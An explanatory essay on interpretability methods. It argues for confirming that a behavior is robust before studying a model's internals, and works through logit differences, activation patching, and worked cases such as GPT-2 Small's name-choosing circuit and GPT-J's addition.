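# Confirming a robust model behavior before doing mechanistic interpretability on it

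## What the advice says and how a behavior is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers typically start with something a model does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network responsible. Since the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has advised newcomers to first establish that the behavior is robust, meaning that the model succeeds well above chance across many varied inputs.

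The behavior needs to be confirmed first because an explanation of a model's internals can only be as reliable as the behavior it explains. Suppose a model picks the right name on the four prompts a researcher happened to try, but performs at chance on the next forty. Then there is no name-picking mechanism to find. The usual tools don't reveal this, because they return a number for every component whether or not the behavior is real. Some of those numbers will be larger than others, and a researcher could mistake the largest for evidence of a mechanism.

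The advice combines three questions that are worth separating: whether the behavior exists, whether it is strong enough to study, and whether it is the behavior the researcher thinks it is. A model can show a strong, reliable behavior that the researcher has misidentified.

### Some vocabulary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, usually of about 50,000. For each token on the list, it computes a logit, a raw score for that token coming next in the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Units called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers.

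A circuit is the subset of a model's components that a researcher claims produces a given behavior. Nanda calls the term fuzzy and poorly defined in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

The standard way to look for a circuit is activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component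 matters for telling the two prompts apart. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest.

Patching therefore detects only the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about the Colosseum's location. If the second prompt replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre, patching locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the sentence is translated into Italian, patching locates the parts that register the language. If the question is about the country instead of the city, patching locates the parts that select the kind of fact to recall. The researcher thus determines which behavior is studied by choosing the prompts, before examining the model's internals.

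### How Nanda has put it over the years

At the end of 2022, in a list of research problems for beginners, Nanda advised them to first understand the behavior as a black box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. They should try many variations of the input, watch how the output changes, and find out what breaks the model's performance. He especially encouraged them to look for inputs on which the model fails, because it is easy to explain a simple behavior with an overly elaborate hypothesis. Suppose Mary is always the second name in a set of prompts and always the right answer. A model that always answers "Mary" may be tracking who gave what to whom, or it may be repeating the second name. Both would give the same output on those prompts, so telling them apart takes a prompt with the names in the other order.

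He also thought a good behavior to study is one the model performs competently. It should be common in the training data, and ideally a person could write a short program to do it. The right answer should be a single token, with one natural wrong answer to compare it with. Once the first token of a longer answer is in the context, the rest is much easier to produce and may involve different and simpler mechanisms, so a score for the whole answer mixes two tasks.

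Nanda follows the same order in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, his tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for examining the internals of language models. He chooses a capability, loads GPT-2 Small, and immediately checks that the model can do the task. He first checks a single prompt, remarks that a careful researcher would average over a range of prompts, and later measures eight.

It is fair to infer from these tips that a weakly performed task yields a misleading mechanism, though Nanda does not say so this flatly. His stated reasons are about tractability and how easy it is to fool oneself, and he even suggested two-digit addition as a project on a model that got 15% of the sums right. The arithmetic of patching independently supports the inference, as the next part shows.

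By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers that the right first step is often to talk to the model and observe what it does, and that careful changes to the prompt are themselves a powerful way to test causal hypotheses. His 2022 advice treated black-box work as preparation for studying the model's internals, but in the later version it may be enough by itself, which fits his own turn away from finding circuits for their own sake. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the current profile of his mentoring stream, treats simple black-box methods and deep study of the internals as equally valid, and recommends that researchers use whichever suits the problem.

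MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs junior researchers with established mentors, and Nanda's entrance task requires applicants to follow the advice under time pressure. For the round that closed on August 29, 2025, applicants picked an interpretability problem, spent about 12 hours on it and at most 20, and submitted a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. Nanda said his ideal application would teach him something new by stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and reporting both clearly. He said he valued skepticism and truth-seeking, among other qualities, and told applicants to start with the obvious method. An applicant who spends ten of the twelve hours studying a model's internals to explain a behavior that then fails to replicate has at best a negative result to submit. Places are also scarce. The following round, due on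 December 23, had about 32 places in a five-week online phase and about 8 in the twelve-week program after it (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*).

### The logit difference

A researcher needs a number to say that a model "does the task well". Nanda prefers the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

Write L(w) for the logit of token w, and Z for the sum of exp(L) over every token in the vocabulary. Softmax gives the probability of w as

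p(w) = exp(L(w)) / Z

and so, taking logarithms,

log p(w) = L(w) − log Z.

Z is the same for every token. Subtract the log probability of one answer from that of another and it cancels:

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = L(Mary) − L(John).

The logit difference is therefore also the difference in log probabilities, and its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means the right and wrong answers are equally probable. A difference of 1 means the right answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 3 means it is about 20 times as probable.

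In the first prompt of the TransformerLens demo, John and Mary go to the store, and the text ends just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. GPT-2 Small assigns "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Their probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, a ratio of about 15.4, which matches exp(2.74) ≈ 15.5 up to rounding.

In that same output, the word "the" scores 15.38, slightly above "John", but this doesn't affect the logit difference. To continue the sentence, the model has to predict whether an article, a pronoun or a name comes next, and also which name. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels anything that raises both equally, so the difference measures only the choice between the two names.

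Contrastive prompts, which differ only in the detail that changes the correct answer, also cancel out a model's bias towards a particular answer. GPT-2 Small favors "John" over "Mary" whatever the sentence, because a bias near its output adds about 1 to the "John" logit relative to the "Mary" logit. If b is this bias and s is the model's skill at the task, the logit difference (correct answer minus incorrect) is s + b when John is correct and s − b when Mary is correct, so the average over the pair is s. A model that has no skill at the task but strongly favors one name therefore averages zero.

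The metric's main strength also creates a weakness. As Nanda points out, when we compare the two names, we assume that the model predicts one of them. If the right name has a probability of 0.3% and the wrong one 0.01%, the logit difference is 3.4, which looks strong, although the model almost never produces either name. The probability or rank of the correct answer shows this immediately.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra work, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. They argue that the components of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. Probability distorts such shifts, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so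 it hides any change too small to flip the answer. They also warn that the logit difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell, and a patch that simply damages the model will often have the second effect. Checking the two logits separately shows which one changed.

Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can overlook components that work against the right answer. They score each patch like this:

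score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference in each of the three runs. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behavior.

The stronger the behavior, the larger the denominator. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The gap is 6, so random variation of 0.2 in the patched run adds only about 0.03 to the score. If the model barely does the task, with logit differences of +0.2 and −0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the same variation adds 0.5. A component with no real role then appears to account for half the behavior. Averaging over many prompts helps, but weaker behaviors require more prompts.

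### The check, step by step

Together, the advice and the metric make a short procedure that should take at most an afternoon for a single-token task on a small model.

1. State the behavior in a sentence that could turn out false. "The model understands names" will not do. "After two names, one of them repeated, the model gives the other a higher logit" will.

2. Write contrastive prompts, with the same number of tokens in each so that positions line up. Swap the key word for a similar one and avoid scrambling it with random noise. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 Small, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal workings.

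3. Measure the average logit difference and its spread. A good average can hide prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer, so count those too, and note how probable the right answer is in absolute terms.

4. Compare the result with chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Between two names that is a logit difference of zero and an accuracy of 50%. A coin gets four prompts out of four once in sixteen tries, so four is too few. It is worth scoring a crude rule as well, such as "always the second name".

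5. Vary the wording: other names, places and objects, another order, a longer sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that produced them. They advise narrow variations while exploring and wide ones when confirming a circuit.

6. Look for failures on purpose, and read them. The inputs that break the behavior are often the quickest guide to what it really is.

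7. Only then open the model. If the behavior has shrunk to something simpler along the way, go back to the first step and restate it.

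## A clean case: GPT-2 Small choosing the right name

Much of the research on circuits has used a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The indirect object is the person who receives something. Each prompt introduces two people, describes one giving something to the other, and stops just before the recipient's name. For example, after "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the next word should be "Mary". IOI has nearly every property that Nanda recommends in a first behavior to study.

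### The behavior and the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such prompts, generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The behavior is therefore strong enough to study. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. Most of the rest went to words other than the two names, since "John gave the bag to" can also continue with "the", "his" or "them".

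The researchers then identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit responsible for this behavior. They describe three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a group of heads called name movers attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to into the output, so they copy "Mary". Two other heads make the right answer less likely, and eight backup heads can take over the copying if the name movers stop working.

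To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. One of the researchers later ran a stricter test, which also scrambled any information inside the circuit that should not matter if the explanation is right. About half of the original logit difference remained, and the amount varied widely from prompt to prompt.

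### Eight prompts, worked through

In the TransformerLens tutorial, Nanda uses logit differences to measure the same behavior on eight prompts, arranged in four pairs. In each pair, the same two people go somewhere together, and the prompts differ only in which person then gives something.

| Names, in order | Score when the first is right | Score when the second is right | Shared part | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
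| John, Mary | 3.202 | 3.337 | 3.27 | 0.07 towards Mary |
| Tom, James | 2.709 | 3.797 | 3.25 | 0.54 towards James |
| Dan, Sid | 1.720 | 5.281 | 3.50 | 1.78 towards Sid |
| Martin, Amy | 2.601 | 5.767 | 4.18 | 1.58 towards Amy |

All eight scores are positive, and their mean is 3.552, almost exactly the figure for the 100,000 prompts.

The last two columns separate skill from bias. Half the sum of a pair's scores is the shared part, which measures skill, and half the difference is the lean, which measures bias. For Dan and Sid, the score is 3.50 − 1.78 when Dan is the right answer and 3.50 + 1.78 when Sid is. The model makes "Sid" about 200 times as probable as "Dan" when Sid is right, but makes "Dan" less than six times as probable as "Sid" when Dan is right.

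Averaging over a pair cancels the lean, which accounts for about nine tenths of the variance among the eight scores. Their standard deviation is 1.37, or 39% of the mean. The IOI researchers found a similar spread, about 40%, across their full set of prompts and said they had no good hypothesis to explain it. Eight prompts are too few to show that such leans also explain that spread, but it would be easy to check.

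For every pair of names in the table, the model leans towards the person named second, although for John and Mary the lean is slight enough to ignore. The model may favor the names James, Sid and Amy, or it may favor whoever comes second. The eight prompts can't separate these explanations, because Dan always comes before Sid.

The nearly even first pair is also inconclusive. On its own, the model's bias towards "John" would produce a lean of about 1 towards John. The measured lean is 0.07 towards Mary, so something else must roughly cancel that bias, and a preference for the second name would be enough.

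Four more pairs would separate the two explanations: the same sentences with the names reversed, as in "When Sid and Dan went to the shops". Write n for the model's preference for the name Sid over Dan, and o for its preference for the second position. In the original pair both favor Sid, so the lean towards Sid is

n + o = 1.78.

In the reversed pair Sid comes first, and the lean towards Sid is n − o. If this lean is also 1.78, word order has no effect, and if it is −1.78, the names have no effect. For anything in between, half the sum of the two leans gives n and half the difference gives o.

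There is good reason to expect the order of the names to matter. Wang and colleagues found that the heads steering the name movers carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first appeared, and that the position signal has the larger effect. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders, which earlier work had not distinguished. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that in GPT-2 Small the circuits depend heavily on the order of the names. A set of prompts with one fixed order is therefore a poor sample of the behavior, although these findings don't prove that the model prefers the second name.

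### Breaking the behavior

A rule that discards any repeated name is obviously vulnerable to prompts where both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues built such prompts by adding a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. The right answer is still "Mary", but the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of the prompts, up from 0.7%. To rule out the extra sentence itself as the cause, they also tried adding sentences about John instead, and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time.

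The researchers thought of these prompts because of the circuit, but they concede that someone could have found them without it. Nanda's advice to look for inputs that break the behavior would lead a researcher to try similar prompts. On the original prompts, "name the recipient" and "name the person mentioned once" always give the same answer, so those prompts can't show which rule the model follows. The distractor sentence separates the two rules, and the result shows that GPT-2 Small relies heavily on repetition. But it must also use something else, because when both names occur twice, a model using only repetition should be wrong about half the time, and GPT-2 Small is wrong about a quarter of the time.

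A peer reviewer objected that *Interpretability in the Wild* defined indirect object identification incorrectly, and a researcher who had helped reply to reviewers later agreed. The program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims. An early abstract described the task as one that "requires logical reasoning", but the later abstract omits that phrase.

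The same reviewer objected to using the mean logit difference instead of a mean absolute difference, which would be more demanding. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean logit difference. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 1 on one and 5 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly even though it is off by 2 on each prompt.

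Later tests on varied prompts support the concern. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each of three kinds. On ordinary prompts, the model's logit difference was 3.48 and the circuit's was 3.12. When the right name occurred twice, they were 2.12 and 2.72, and when it occurred three times, they were 1.23 and 3.17. So the circuit did better than the model on the prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. Isolating the circuit cuts the routes by which a repeated "Mary" could reach the heads that detect repetition, and leaves open only the route from the second "John". The signal to avoid a name therefore always marks John, the wrong answer.

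The circuit also explains the model's successes much better than its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Adding some of the heads the circuit leaves out raised agreement on errors to about 75% on a fresh set of prompts. The model made only 225 errors on the 26,000 prompts in that set. When errors are this rare, an explanation can miss nearly all of them and still have very high average agreement with the model.

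A robust behavior also doesn't have to come from a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of IOI, for example by changing the number of people in the sentence, and searched for a circuit on each. They compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did. Rai and colleagues share Nanda's starting point. They write that circuit study "is only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits", and they tested each model only on tasks it did reasonably well. Their results suggest that a researcher who has confirmed the behavior on one kind of sentence should expect to explain it only for that kind.

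### What each metric misses

The 99.3% success rate comes from comparing two names and ignoring every other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting a prompt as a success only if the model produced the right name. By that standard, GPT-2 Small succeeded on 79.7% of the paper's own 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

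They looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can label. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the choice of name. But removing the feature didn't help, as accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the analysis on four other random samples of prompts, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time. The failures on "the keys" persisted in every sample, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi concluded that the behavioral effect was real but their first explanation of it was wrong.

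The model may instead be continuing "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". It would then fail this test without having confused the two people. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model produced, so this is a guess. The original 99.3% can't confirm it, because the list of IOI objects in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a ring, a bone and a necklace but no keys. Reading a few dozen failed outputs would settle the question in minutes.

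If the guess is right, the logit difference would have looked normal throughout. In the tutorial's first prompt, the logits of "the" and "them" are less than 3 below that of "Mary". Suppose a different object lowered the logits of both names by 3 and left all other logits unchanged. The logit difference would still be 2.74, but "the" and "them" would both rank above "Mary", whose probability would drop from 70% to about 12%.

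Measuring the probability of the right name reveals this problem, but it can fail to reveal heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this with two such heads. They corrupted each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03. Patching in a harmful head should lower that probability, but it can't fall below zero, so the largest possible drop was 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the harmful heads had an effect of only −0.022, so it wasn't detected. They detected both heads using the logit difference, which can fall below zero. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and they couldn't detect either head with it.

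Accuracy hides small contributions, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that it can make one head among many look like the whole mechanism because that head happens to be the one that changes the model's answer. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

That is also the question to answer in a first black-box check, before any patching. So it makes sense to start with the word the model ranks first, and to bring in the logit difference once it's clear that the model is choosing between the two names.

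### The streetlight objection

The IOI researchers called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because it studies the behaviors that are easy to see and neglects the rest. They had picked IOI largely because it is crisp and algorithmic, and they said it was probably unrepresentative of the behaviors people might want to understand. When researchers choose tasks they expect to succeed at, the published cases will make models look easier to interpret than they are. The advice to confirm a robust behavior first adds to this selection, since it steers people away from behaviors that are weak, rare or hard to score.

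Nanda granted most of this in his 2022 list of problems, where he wrote that research on "less cherry-picked problems is what we actually want". But he thought beginners should learn the skills on clean, tractable tasks and try harder ones later. He also thought that IOI had taught the field a good deal. Researchers studying it discovered the backup heads and found that the model reuses heads for different purposes. Some of the heads that detect the repeated name also help continue repeated sequences of text. Researchers can also check new methods against a circuit they already understand.

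Some evidence suggests that such lessons carry over. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found that part of it has a more general function than IOI, which is to copy one item from a list of options. The study followed Nanda's advice in moving to a larger model, because GPT-2 Small performed poorly on its second task. His reply is a convincing defense of IOI as a training exercise and test bed. It doesn't address the worry about selection, because success on tasks chosen for their clarity is only weak evidence that the same methods will work on important ones.

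## Weak cases: arithmetic and factual recall at the edge of a model's ability

Few behaviors are as clear-cut as choosing the right name. In his 2022 list of problems, Nanda also proposed studying how language models add two-digit numbers. He put the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at 15%, and that of GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, at 50%. He thought these accuracies were high enough that "something real should be happening", but that smaller models wouldn't be good enough to study. He advised trying several input formats and, for any task, starting with the smallest model that can do it.

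A score of 15% sounds like a poor place to start. Whether it is depends on what guessing would earn.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, and a guess is right with probability c. Its accuracy A is

A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c).

On a task with two possible answers, c is 0.5, and an accuracy of 55% gives k = 0.10. Out of 100 questions, the model can answer 10 and guesses on the other 90, getting 45 of those right. Researchers commonly keep only the prompts the model got right, but here 45 of those 55 prompts (82%) would be lucky guesses.

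Even the 55% accuracy may be the result of guessing. On 100 two-choice questions, the number of right answers from guessing has a standard deviation of 5, so 55 is only one standard deviation above chance. It takes about 400 questions for 55% to be two standard deviations above chance.

Guessing rarely works for addition, because two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible sums. The best fixed guess is 99, which is the sum of 100 of the 10,000 pairs and so is right 1% of the time. At GPT-J's accuracy of 15%, the same formula gives k ≈ 0.14, and luck accounts for fewer than one in fifteen of the correct answers. That 15% is therefore much better evidence of an ability than 55% on a two-choice task.

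Beating blind guessing doesn't show that a model can add. A model that could only narrow a sum to ten consecutive numbers, and then picked one at random, would score 10% without being able to add. So an accuracy of 15% is good evidence that the model uses the two numbers, but weaker evidence that it adds them. The model's wrong answers would help distinguish adding from estimating, because an estimator's errors should all be smaller than ten.

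### What GPT-J does when it adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums and measured an accuracy of 80.5%. They put the instruction "Output ONLY a number." before each sum because the model did significantly worse without it. Nanda's 15% came from a different evaluation, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. But its effect supports his advice on formats, since a weak score may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

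Two other open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, scored 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark still concentrated on GPT-J because its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, have a simpler design than Llama's. A less accurate model can be the better choice if it does the task well enough and is easier to study.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that GPT-J represents each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and adding one is a turn of 36 degrees. Adding the angles for 3 and 4, which are 108 and 144 degrees, gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. The method is called the "Clock" algorithm because it adds angles around a circle. Nanda had earlier found it in small models trained on modular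 arithmetic and suggested looking for similar sine and cosine patterns in GPT-J.

In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits.

The evidence for the helix is strong. In activation patching experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in their fitted helix instead of the real activation for the first number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression of the activation, reached 6.13, and a polynomial fit reached 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal role, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

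"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" leaves the addition step unexplained. It suggests that the model may use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but attempts to isolate that computation failed. The helix for the sum also fits Llama less well, and the paper suggests that Llama may use other methods too.

All their patching experiments used only sums that the model got right. This filter is reasonable for addition. Even at 15% accuracy, it would leave about 1,500 sums, very few of them right by chance. It would help little on the two-choice task above, where a guess is right about half the time.

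### Choosing a model that can do the task

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose their model based on its ability. They wanted to know how a model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They scored each model by the letter it ranked highest and, separately, by the answer text it ranked highest.

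| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Chance accuracy is 25%. By the formula above, the middle model recalls about 9% of the answers when scored by text, but only about 1% when scored by letter. It can recall some answers but can't pick the matching letters. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that only require matching an option to its label. Only the largest model did better than chance on them.

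They therefore studied the largest model, and only on six topics where it did especially well. They found that 45 of the more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP layers supplied 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. Some of the heads appeared to select an option by its place in the list. Even for this strong behavior, that explanation was incomplete. It worked for the usual labels A to D but only partly when the researchers replaced them with random letters.

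Size is only a rough guide to ability, so the only safe course is to measure the particular model on the particular task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, reports how four models performed on several tasks. Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, scored 100% on a set of simple multiple-choice questions about colors, while GPT-2 Small scored 6%. But on indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small scored 92%, while Llama-3.1 8B, which is some seventy times larger, scored 71%.

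Mueller and colleagues make Nanda's advice a condition of analysis. They write that for the results to mean anything, "the model generally should be able to perform the task well", including on the altered prompts used for patching. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, gives the threshold as at least 75% accuracy. GPT-J's accuracy would be below that threshold on Nanda's figure but would meet it with the better prompt.

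A fixed accuracy threshold doesn't account for correct guesses. If k is the fraction of questions a model can answer without guessing, 75% accuracy corresponds to a k of one half on a two-choice task, two thirds on a four-choice task, and nearly three quarters on addition. A threshold on k would hold all three tasks to the same standard.

### How a weak behavior distorts patching

The patching score is the shift in logit difference divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so when a behavior is weak, small stray shifts can produce large scores. With logit differences of +0.1 and −0.1, a shift of 0.1 scores 50%. If stray shifts in GPT-2 Small have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 46 of its 144 attention heads would score above 50% or below −50% without having any role in the task.

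Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, observed this problem in whole circuits. They define a model's behavior on a prompt as the change in its output between the corrupted and clean versions. A circuit's unfaithfulness is then

|circuit's behavior − model's behavior| / |model's behavior|,

so 0 is a perfect match. They studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the model has to follow "the book on the table" with a singular verb. Most prompts of one kind had low scores, but one reached about 20, and about 80 when they allowed the circuit more connections. Their outputs are differences in probability, so a score of 20 could mean that the model's behavior was 0.01 and the circuit missed it by 0.2.

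The extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the model's behavior was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with a strong behavior. The circuits that looked worst were therefore often not the ones that differed most from the model.

Division is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that as the behavior weakens, the contributions of the most important connections shrink much more than those of the minor ones, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of the behavior. They consider the variation largely benign and recommend leniency towards prompts with small effects, but it is also a reason for researchers to avoid such prompts when choosing what to study.

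Averaging the effects over all prompts before dividing helps when the model is weak on only a few prompts. If it is weak throughout the task, the average gap is small too, so averaging doesn't solve the problem. Reporting the raw logit differences next to the ratio at least lets readers see this.

### Right answers without recall

A high score can also come from an ability other than the one the researcher has in mind. Nanda's example was the French actress Danielle Darrieux. GPT-2 completes "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" with "French", but it may not be recalling a fact about her. The name sounds French, and a model could easily learn to associate French-sounding names with the language.

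Influential studies of factual recall used 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, on the assumption that a correct answer meant recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that the model probably completed 510 of them using shortcuts such as the sound of a name. Another check flagged 365 as being about facts too obscure for the model to have memorized.

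They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork. They counted an answer as confident only if it appeared among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. For the shortcut set, they invented people so that the model could not have memorized anything about them.

Next they applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name and restores one internal state at a time. For exact recall, the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name mattered most, which is where the earlier studies had located stored facts. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for shortcuts no position stood out.

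Mixing the sets should worry a researcher. The average over 330 recall prompts, 340 shortcut prompts and 330 guesses again peaked in the middle layers, even though two thirds of the prompts didn't have that pattern on their own.

The sets also differ in other ways, since invented people are unlike famous ones. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that some doubtful prompts got through their filters, which show only that a shortcut was possible. Their results also varied with the probability of the model's answer, so confidence may explain part of the contrast. The case for separating the prompts before tracing them is still convincing.

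A quick black-box test for Darrieux is to replace the name with an invented one that sounds equally French. If the model still answers "French", a French-sounding name is enough to produce the answer, although the model may also have stored the fact. Prompts about French speakers whose names don't sound French are better for studying recall, because guessing from the name would give the wrong answer.

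### Are circuits less stable where performance is weaker?

If weak behavior adds noise, repeated searches for a circuit should give less consistent results when the model is worse at the task. None of the studies here tests this directly, but several come close.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change slightly. They resampled the original prompts to make 100 new datasets and searched for a circuit on each. They then measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three standard tasks, including indirect object identification. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest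 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

Circuits are often unstable even on popular tasks, and a strong behavior doesn't guarantee a stable circuit. Circuits in Llama-3.2 1B were less stable than those in the smaller GPT-2 Small, but the study didn't compare stability with accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of model size from that of skill at the task.

The search method and the wording of the prompts also account for some of the instability. Wu and colleagues developed a search method whose circuits agreed across samples at least as well as the leading method's, and often better. They also found that in GPT-2 Small, the sentence patterns for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. A researcher comparing a weak task with a strong one would have to hold both the method and the wording fixed.

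The MIB results allow a rough comparison across tasks. The table gives Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on each task and the distance between the model and circuits of various sizes, all found with edge attribution patching. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and random circuits score about 0.74.

| Task | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easy | 93% | 0.11 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 92% | 0.01 |
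| Questions about colors | 92% | 0.09 |
| Science questions, hard | 79% | 0.18 |
| Indirect object identification | 71% | 0.01 |

The two sets of science questions have the same format, and the circuits fit worse on the harder one, as expected. But indirect object identification has the lowest accuracy in the table and ties for the best fit. The type of task seems to matter more than accuracy, at least in this range. These figures measure how well circuits match the model, not whether repeated searches find the same circuit.

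GPT-J's arithmetic offers a cleaner test because only the wording and the strength of the behavior would change, while the weights and the sums stayed the same. A researcher could search for circuits on the same sums with and without the instruction that improves accuracy, resample the prompts many times in each condition, and compare the overlap.

### Failures need explaining too

People often want to understand a model because it fails, and studying only what it does well may not help them. For example, the circuit for choosing names matched few of GPT-2 Small's errors. Mueller and colleagues discard every wrong answer in the part of their benchmark that looks for specific concepts inside a model, and they leave explaining failures as a possible extension.

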